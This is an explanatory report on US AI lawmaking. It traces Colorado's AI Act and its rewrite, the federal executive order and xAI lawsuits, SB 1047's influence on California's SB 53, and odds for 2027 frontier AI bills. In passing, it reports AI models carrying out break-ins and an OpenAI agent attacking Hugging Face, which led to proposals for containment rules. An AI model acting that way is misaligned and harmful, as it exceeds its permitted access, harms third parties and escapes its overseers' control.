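Less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself promised to revise the law. In their letter (State of Colorado, 2024), they also said they were open to delaying it.

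Legislators tried and failed to rewrite or delay the law in their regular session of 2025. That August, Polis put it on the agenda of a special session called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Consumer advocates and some technology companies reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). The deal collapsed on Monday, mainly over how far AI developers and the companies using their systems should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez then reduced his bill to one change, moving the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest.

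On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit challenging the law, brought by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement three days later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* instead describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI for now. Both may be right, since courts often turn such agreements into orders.

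Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that repeals the old duties takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so those duties seem to have taken legal effect on 30 June 2026. But only the attorney general, Weiser, could enforce them, and he said he would not do so that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

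The table applies the checklist to both laws. The entries for 2024 come mostly from the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). "Deployers" are organisations that use a system to make decisions about people.

| Question | 2024 law | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences decisions on jobs, homes, loans, schooling and similar matters |
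| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments, yearly reviews, reports of discrimination to the attorney general, notice and appeals for consumers | Documentation for deployers, notice to consumers, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, correction of data, human review |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
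| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | Probably the same, but with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |
| Exemptions | Some small businesses, and insurers and banks under comparable rules | Insurers under comparable rules, most health care uses, federally regulated medical devices |

The biggest loss is the duty of reasonable care. A company can now meet the AI law's requirements by giving notices and reviewing complaints, even if its software discriminates. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new law divides liability under it between developers and deployers according to fault. It also voids many contracts that would shift that liability between them.

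The rewrite was milder than the one proposed in the 2024 letter. The letter proposed focusing on developers, replacing advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and sending consumers' appeals to the attorney general. The present law still covers deployers, requires notice before a decision and gives people a human review by the deployer, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It is stricter than the 2024 law in one respect. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it applies to organisations of any size, so it has no equivalent of the exemption that Scherer disliked.

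However, enforcement looks weak. If a lender uses a scoring tool to turn down 100 people and sends none of them the required explanation, the penalty could reach $2 million, assuming each omission is a separate violation and the $20,000 maximum still applies. But the lender pays nothing if the attorney general treats this as an innocent first offence and the lender sends the explanations within 60 days of a warning. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the law would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days' work a week, to write rules and oversee employers, lenders and landlords across the state. The department can also use other staff.

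The attorney general can also affect how far the law reaches. The law covers a tool only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, and the attorney general may, but need not, adopt rules clarifying this test. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the draft rules of August 2026 offered a low and a high threshold. The choice could determine, for example, whether the law covers a score that a manager glances at before rejecting an applicant. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups were still asking for changes and more time.

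### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Federal Register published it five days later. An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't repeal or override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress had not passed the broad preemption that Trump wanted.

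The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a review of state AI laws identifying "onerous" ones, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order also seeks to restrict federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that do not comply with the national framework it proposes, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

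Each of these powers has limits. The task force can bring or join a case, but judges decide it under the Constitution and existing federal law. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could sue if an agency imposed a grant condition that Congress had not authorised. Even without a court victory, the order may lead legislators to drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or a delayed grant.

The clearest results by December 2026 were in court. In the Colorado suit, the federal government directly joined litigation against a state AI law for the first time, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement 20 days later, but this is weak evidence that the suit caused the rewrite, because the state's leaders had promised in 2024 to revise the law and a deadline was seven weeks away. The suit probably added pressure to a change that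 was already likely. Federal officials kept using the old law as an example. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July proposal named it even though Colorado had already voted to replace it.

In July 2026 xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation, on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images from ordinary pictures. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Because the refusal rested mostly on the delay, it is weak evidence about whether such bans violate free speech.

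States also kept passing AI laws after the order. Brennen's half-year count was only slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025. The order may have contributed to that small drop, but the number of AI laws varies from year to year for many other reasons.

### Strength against the chance of passing

CSIS compared six state frontier bills and found that the strictest approaches failed, while moderate ones close to existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Six bills are too few to show how much each clause lowers a bill's chances of becoming law, but the pattern fits the governors' objections to broad bills.

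Colorado's two laws are a closer comparison because they had the same lead sponsor. The 2024 bill won its final votes by 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6 for the replacement. The stricter bill had enough votes to pass, so it did not need to be weakened to become law. The sponsor gained a law that the governor supported and that industry was less likely to attack before it took effect.

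Supporters of weak laws argue that legislators can build on them, because a first law settles definitions, gives an office some experience, and makes the next step look smaller. Illinois's 2026 frontier law is encouraging evidence, since it requires independent audits, which California and New York had both dropped the year before. But Illinois went further than other states rather than strengthening a law of its own. California did add to its own rules in 2026 with SB 813, but the system in that law is voluntary.

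The opposing argument is that a weak law uses up the political opportunity to pass a stronger one. Legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask lawmakers to wait years to see how the law works before changing it. Public attention may have moved on by then. A weak state law can also become the model for a federal law that stops other states from going further.

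A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 10 units and a weak one 3. The strict bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing this year, and the weak bill 60 per cent. If nothing passes, there is a 30 per cent chance of a strict law later. The expected value of trying the strict bill is:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

If *q* is the chance that legislators later turn the weak law into a strict one, the expected value of trying the weak bill is:

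0.6 × (3 + 7*q*) + 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 + 4.2*q*

The weak bill is the better choice if *q* is above about 17 per cent. If the weak law removes any later chance of a strict one, *q* is zero and the strict bill wins by 3.7 to 3. If the weak law leaves that chance at 30 per cent, the weak bill wins by about 4.3 to 3.7. With these numbers, the weak bill is worth passing even if it lowers the chance of a strict law later, as long as it doesn't cut that chance by almost half, from 30 per cent to about 17.

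Some drafting choices can raise *q*. Colorado's cure period expires on 1 January 2030, so companies will lose that protection unless legislators vote to keep it. The attorney general must report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 on the cases filed and the cure periods offered. If the reports show that companies ignored the law until they received a warning, supporters of stronger rules will have evidence they lacked in 2026.

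## Tracing whether a failed bill shaped a later law

When a law resembles a bill that failed a few years earlier, the bill's supporters often claim some of the credit. This implies that without the failed bill, the law would have come later, contained different rules or not existed at all. Resemblance alone does not prove this, because the same events and advocates may have produced both texts.

Suppose a frontier AI bill fails in each of 100 hypothetical states, and 70 of them pass a frontier AI law within two years. If only 40 would have done so without the earlier bill, then 30 of the 70 laws, or 43 per cent, depended on it, although supporters could point to an earlier failed bill in all 70 states.

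Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the bill, so the evidence is indirect. The relevant evidence depends on how the bill is supposed to have influenced the later law.

### Four ways a failed bill can matter

Drafters of a later law may reuse a failed bill's text. Desrochers writes in *Why does Congress introduce bills never meant to become law?* that Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban TikTok from government devices made little progress at first but became law inside a larger bill in 2022. The quickest reuse happens with hitchhikers, bills that become law inside another bill in the same Congress.

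A failed bill can also settle arguments inside a coalition. Allies who write a doomed bill together still have to agree on whom it covers and who enforces it. If they later win power, they can start from that agreement.

A failed bill may also shape a later law by making an idea more familiar. The political scientist John Kingdon called this "softening up" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). People who want a policy promote it for years through bills, speeches and hearings, so that officials are used to it when a chance to act arrives. The later law doesn't have to reuse any of the bill's wording. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) gives the example of the requirement to buy health insurance, which appeared in Republican bills in Congress in 1993, then in Massachusetts's 2006 reform, and then in the Democrats' Affordable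 Care Act.

Finally, a bill can provoke its opponents. Companies that feel threatened may hire lobbyists, fund candidates or ask Congress to override state laws, which could leave the bill's supporters worse off than if they had never introduced it.

### What happened to bills that were meant to fail

The main study of what becomes of doomed bills is Jeremy Gelman's *Losing to Win* (2020). It covers "dead-on-arrival" bills, which a majority party brings to the House or Senate floor although insiders know they will fail. Gelman's earlier article *Rewarding Dysfunction* (2017) sets out three conditions that a bill must meet:

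- It has no chance of becoming law under the people then in power.
- Attaching it to other proposals would not get it enacted either.
- Policymakers and outside observers both know that it is doomed.

The House Republicans' 2011 bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act met all three criteria. An extreme opening offer in a real negotiation does not count as a messaging bill, because its sponsors expect the negotiation to produce a law.

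Gelman identified 226 of these bills from 2003 to 2012. For each, he recorded when leaders brought it to a vote, whether interest groups supported it, and whether it became law the next time the party controlled both Congress and the White House. The 2017 article counts 270 bills for the same ten years, so the number evidently depends a good deal on how strictly one applies the conditions.

Some of the bills became law. House Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which gave workers more time to sue over pay discrimination, while George W. Bush was president and it had no chance of becoming law. It was one of the first bills Obama signed in 2009. But Gelman writes in a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that most dead-on-arrival bills never pass. He gives no exact number there, but this implies that fewer than half of the 226 became law.

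In 2020, just after House Democrats had passed a policing bill that the Republican Senate would not take up, Gelman argued that the floor vote itself had improved the bill's chances of later becoming law. He estimated that if Democrats had waited until 2021 to vote on it, the bill would have had "an almost zero chance of becoming law". In his view, voting in 2020 almost guaranteed it serious consideration if they won full control, and a much better chance of enactment. He said this held even after allowing for a more liberal Congress.

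His explanation is mostly about agreement within the party. Before a vote, leaders have to resolve their members' differences and win over allied groups. The vote then puts members on record. Gelman's dissertation, *Why Bills Fail*, adds that interest groups reward the party for these votes, and the party in return adopts the bill as its working proposal.

Democrats did win full control in 2021, which allows a rough check. The House passed the policing bill again that March, but it died in the Senate. So did a bill to make Washington, D.C., a state, which the House had passed in 2020 and passed again in 2021. In 2022, Democrats enacted a narrower version of a plan to lower prescription drug prices that the House had passed in December 2019. They used reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster. This fits Gelman's warning that most of these bills would still fail unless Democrats weakened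 the filibuster or won some Republican support.

The floor vote probably has a smaller effect than the comparison suggests. According to Gelman, leaders give floor time first to the bills with the most political value, and they bring up more doomed bills when they expect to win the next election. A bill that gets a vote is therefore likely to be a party priority already, shortly before the party takes power. It would have had a better chance than other bills of becoming law even without the vote. A fairer test would compare two bills with equal support, one of which missed its vote for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of floor time.

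The study also covers only bills that majority parties brought to the floor in Congress. The superintelligence ban by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar came from the minority and never got a vote, so Gelman's results give no reason to expect it to become law later. From January 2027, Democrats will hold both chambers under a Republican president, as they did when they passed the Ledbetter bill. If they bring a frontier AI bill to the floor knowing that President Trump will veto it, that bill will be the kind Gelman studied.

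### Matching the wording of bills

Reused text is the easiest kind of influence to find, because a computer can search for it. In their study of the Affordable Care Act, Wilkerson and colleagues used an algorithm that biologists use to compare genes. They split every published version of all 11,081 bills from the Congress of 2009 and 2010 into 119,704 sections. Comparing each section with every other would have meant 7.2 billion comparisons, so they kept only the 1.6 million pairs that shared several ten-word sequences.

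The algorithm then looked for the best-matching stretch of text in each pair. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched character subtracts 1. Extra text on one side creates a gap, which costs 5 points plus half a point per character. A short example comes from a rule on breaks for nursing mothers, which was in a failed Senate bill, S. 1244, and later in the act:

| Source | Text, with punctuation removed |
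|---|---|
| S. 1244 | an employer shall provide - - - - reasonable break time for an employee |
| Affordable Care Act | an employer shall provide a a reasonable break time for an employee |

The two versions share 63 characters, counting spaces, which earns 126 points at two points each. The act has four extra characters, because one "a" labels a sub-paragraph and the other is an ordinary word. That gap subtracts 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 points, so the score is 119.

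Wilkerson and colleagues required a score above 1,046, which takes at least 524 matching characters, about a long paragraph. They chose this threshold after people read 3,400 matches and judged which contained the same policy idea. They also removed standard clauses, such as those setting up a commission or requiring a report.

Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72 per cent) matched a section of an earlier bill. The matches came from 204 bills, only four of which became law under their own numbers. Many were with committee versions of the same health reform, but some were with less closely related bills. For example, the provision on nursing homes matched a bill by Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had worked on the subject since the late 1990s. Democratic leaders kept his language even after he announced that he would not support the act.

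The method accepts some false matches and misses some real ones. In the first round of testing, only 65 per cent of the matches it accepted were shared ideas. Most of the rest were standard clauses, and the researchers improved the filter before producing their results. The method caught 97 per cent of the shared ideas in the test, but the test included only pairs that already had wording in common. If a later law says that "firms must let nursing staff take time to pump", the computer will probably never compare it with S. 1244. A search for matching text would therefore miss most softening up.

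Even identical wording can't show which text influenced the other. Wilkerson and colleagues write that their methods "cannot establish causality". The bill that became law may have been published first and inspired the one that failed, or an interest group may have given the same draft to both sponsors.

Shared drafts occur in AI legislation. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. It counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a counterpart in the bill that was at least 80 per cent alike.

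| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes at most 25 similar bills, or 1.4 per cent of the total. One of them, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the template's part on data security. The count also depends on the researchers' choice of threshold, which excluded a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's template.

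The Lawyers' Committee published its template in December 2023, and four bills from that year resemble it. The template cannot have been their source unless sponsors introduced or amended the bills after it came out. It may instead be based on those bills, or all five texts may be based on an older one. A reader who relied only on similarity scores could easily mistake the direction of influence.

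Pham and colleagues did not compare failed AI bills with later laws, so their counts don't show how often a law's text came from one. For now, researchers have to check each law individually.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best-documented case is in California. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Although SB 1047 failed, it was not a messaging bill, since both chambers had passed it and Wiener had been willing to amend it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" against harm with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and added public reporting.

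The table compares the two texts, using the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, CSIS and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 training operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
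| Safety plan | Required before training starts | Published framework, reviewed every year |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned in some cases | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
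| Computing providers | Must check who their customers are | No duties |
| New regulator | A board for frontier models | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, starting with a plan |
| Loss of control over a model | Not a listed risk | A listed risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

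For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million in the failed bill to $1 million in SB 53. Wiener had proposed $10 million in SB 53 too, but legislators cut it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

A group of experts links the two bills. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety rules but rejected any that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

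One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Even so, the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Their main omission was serious discussion of legal liability, and SB 53 left liability out too. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that when Wiener announced his amendments, he ended one message with the words "No liability".

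The people involved describe the connection differently, and each had a reason for his account. Newsom presented SB 53 as the product of expert advice, which made signing it look consistent with his veto of SB 1047. Wiener's press release, published by the California State Senate, mentions the veto but says that SB 53 writes into law the safety commitments AI companies had already made voluntarily. That was a sensible way to present a bill to a governor who had rejected the previous one. Stanford Law School gives a less favorable account, in which California's political process rejected SB 1047's stronger provisions and accepted only transparency and incident reporting.

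CSIS offers a rival explanation for the similarities. It compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice and commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024. All nine require a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some public disclosure. CSIS attributes this to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on all of them at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the European code and the California report. On this view, California might have passed a law based on published safety frameworks even without SB 1047.

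SB 1047's influence on SB 53 is easier to trace in some provisions than in others. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute have the clearest link. Wiener's first version of SB 53, in early 2025, contained little else, and he introduced it months before the working group's final report, so the report can't have been their source. The duty to publish a safety framework is harder to trace because it could have come from SB 1047, the working group, the European code or the companies' own practice.

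SB 1047 probably also affected what SB 53 left out, an influence that a search for matching text would miss. Wiener had learned from the veto and the fight before it which clauses would lose him the most support, and he dropped nearly all of them.

New York's RAISE Act is weak evidence of what would have happened without SB 1047 because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also drew on that bill. Its original fines of $10 million and then $30 million look like SB 1047's percentages applied to a $100 million model. Europe is a better comparison, since its code was not based on the California bill. The European code suggests that safety frameworks would have spread anyway, but not that California would have made them compulsory in 2025. SB 1047 had a good deal to do with that timing, because its veto led to the working group and its sponsor was ready with another bill.

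The evidence for softening up is more mixed. San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition to SB 1047, while Transformer describes the industry's resistance to SB 53 as quieter. Legislators may have got used to the idea of regulating frontier models. But SB 53 also required much less, which would have reduced opposition even if nobody's views had changed. The California State Assembly records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 for SB 53, but that vote was on an early version, before Wiener added the duties on developers.

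Outside audits are a better test because both bills required them at some point. If a year of debate had made audits acceptable in California, they should have stayed in SB 53, but lawmakers removed them.

### Whether SB 1047 provoked a backlash

SB 1047 provoked opposition while it was pending, some of it misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists false claims by opponents, including some about the "kill switch". A California State Assembly analysis clarified that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled, so open models that people had downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

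It is harder to show that the bill caused what the industry did after the veto. The most expensive effort was Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

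The overlap with SB 1047's opponents suggests a connection, but the timing points at least as much to later events. The network appeared eleven months after the veto. By then New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, SB 53 was moving in California, and the US Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The cryptocurrency industry, whose donors included Andreessen Horowitz, had also shown in the 2024 elections how effective this kind of spending could be. Any of these could have persuaded AI investors to spend on elections even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

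The case that SB 1047 encouraged preemption is a little stronger. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter arguing that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI safety. Nine months later, the House voted for a moratorium on state AI laws. So SB 1047 had prompted at least one large company to make this argument before Congress took up preemption.

But supporters of the moratorium mostly complained about the number of state bills, and SB 1047 was only one bill, which had already failed. In his executive order of December 2025, Trump singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress would probably still have faced a campaign for preemption if SB 1047 had never existed. The bill may have caused that campaign to start earlier and made frontier developers more eager to join.

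Better evidence would include donors' messages to investors that cited SB 1047 as a reason to give. Records would also help if they showed that the bill's opponents increased their political donations soon after it advanced, while similar companies that had ignored the bill did not.

### Grading claims of influence

These grades run from the weakest evidence to the strongest. They are a working scale, not one that political scientists have tested.

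| Grade | Evidence | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A similar proposal came later | Influence is possible | Senator John Kennedy's kill-switch bill came two years after SB 1047, but also just after AI companies disclosed break-ins by their models |
| 2 | Long passages match, or the same people took part | One text may have drawn on the other, or both on a common source; shared people suggest a motive or a route | SB 1047's opponents later funded Leading the Future |
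| 3 | Documents from the time connect the two | The failed bill probably contributed | The SB 1047 veto led to the working group, whose report SB 53 set out to follow |
| 4 | Documents or text connect a particular clause, and other sources are unlikely | The clause probably came from the failed bill | CalCompute in SB 53; breaks for nursing mothers in the Affordable Care Act |
| 5 | Similar cases without the failed bill turned out differently | An estimate of how much difference the bill made | Gelman's comparison of bills with and without a floor vote comes closest, but leaders chose which bills got one |

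The grade should apply to a particular claim, not to the whole law. The claim that SB 1047 gave California its public computing plan reaches grade 4, while the claim that it made legislators comfortable with regulating frontier AI is closer to grade 2. A sponsor's statements deserve some caution at every grade. Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, claimed credit for the rule on nursing mothers, which is believable mainly because her failed bill was identical to S. 1244 and appeared months before the act.

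Some of these grades could rise with fairly little work. Nobody seems to have published a section-by-section comparison of SB 53 with SB 1047, the working group's report, the European code and the framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025. An unusual phrase found only in the two California bills would be good evidence that Wiener's staff had started from the vetoed text.

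## Estimating the chances of a current bill

Three serious frontier AI bills were circulating in Congress in early December 2026, and none had a realistic chance of becoming law before that Congress ended a month later. A forecast for any of them therefore has to be about the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and President Trump will still be able to veto bills.

### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

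Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act is Lori Trahan's revision of the bill she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

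All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee the testing of advanced models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A licensing process | No binding federal safety standards |
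| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow. A company that needs a licence can't release its model until the regulator has reviewed it, but if it can release the model unless the government objects, an overworked regulator may let a dangerous one through. Companies therefore have more reason to fight licensing, although Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

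SAFE AI is the strictest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because AI companies use their newest models for their own research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

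Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, its main duties would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office, so his administration would mainly have the emergency power.

FRONTIER has changed more than the other two. Its sponsors presented the July version as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers that had spent more on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A spending test covers start-ups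 with huge training costs and little revenue, which New York's amended RAISE Act mostly exempts.

One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee markup in September, but the House left for the election in the middle of that month. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a sponsor, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

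Trahan may have lost a Republican partner by giving up preemption, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it. Preemption also drew opposition from people who want strict rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER came, the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

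None of these texts could have become law in the Congress that ends in January, and sponsors who published them in December must have known it. The texts look more like opening drafts for 2027 than messaging bills. Beyer said the SAFE AI sponsors were still seeking advice on the text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Voters don't see most of that work, so it is some evidence that the sponsors want a law. There is less evidence of this for MONITOR, because a senator can introduce a bill alone in an afternoon.

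### The calendar and the votes

Pending bills expire on 3 January 2027, so Schiff and Trahan will have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE AI sponsors have not yet introduced theirs. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election. The possible bills were the July version of FRONTIER and a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that still seemed far from a deal. Neither had become law by early December.

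The next Congress will sit until January 2029. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
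| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An AI safety bill could plausibly win the support of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley has sponsored a strict one, and John Kennedy has sponsored a kill-switch bill. Overriding a veto is much harder, so the president's position probably matters more than the filibuster.

That position is difficult to read. Trump has repeatedly asked for preemption, which none of the three bills offers. But Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This may make the administration more willing to accept a law requiring audits, or it may see no need for one.

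It is also unclear which committees will handle the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea in November to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. A new panel could be receptive to a frontier bill, or it could spend most of 2027 hiring staff and holding hearings.

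Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, which gives members a reason to act. These voters do not necessarily support rules for frontier AI, though, and a member could satisfy many of them with a bill on electricity prices.

### Fixing the question

"Will the SAFE AI Act pass?" is too vague to forecast. It leaves out the deadline, and it doesn't settle what happens if Congress enacts half the text under another title. A better version asks what will have happened by 3 January 2029, as judged on 5 December 2026, and allows three answers:

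- **Its own name.** A bill called the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by at least one of its three drafters, becomes law.
- **Inside another bill.** A different act becomes law and includes both government testing of frontier models before release and a power to block them, in wording taken mainly from the SAFE AI text.
- **Failure.** Anything else happens.

The last answer includes some outcomes that safety advocates would welcome. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed only that bill, the SAFE AI Act would count as having failed under this question, even though CAISI, its regulator, would be more secure. Anyone interested in that outcome would need a separate forecast.

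### From the base rate to an estimate

About 2.5 per cent of federal AI bills become law under their own numbers, which is the starting point. The next step is to turn this probability into odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

0.025 / 0.975 = 1/39, or about 0.026

Odds are convenient because each new piece of evidence multiplies them. The multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is how common a feature is among bills that become law divided by how common it is among bills that fail. If 60 per cent of successful bills and 30 per cent of failed ones have some feature, the ratio is 2, so a bill with that feature has its odds doubled. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds.

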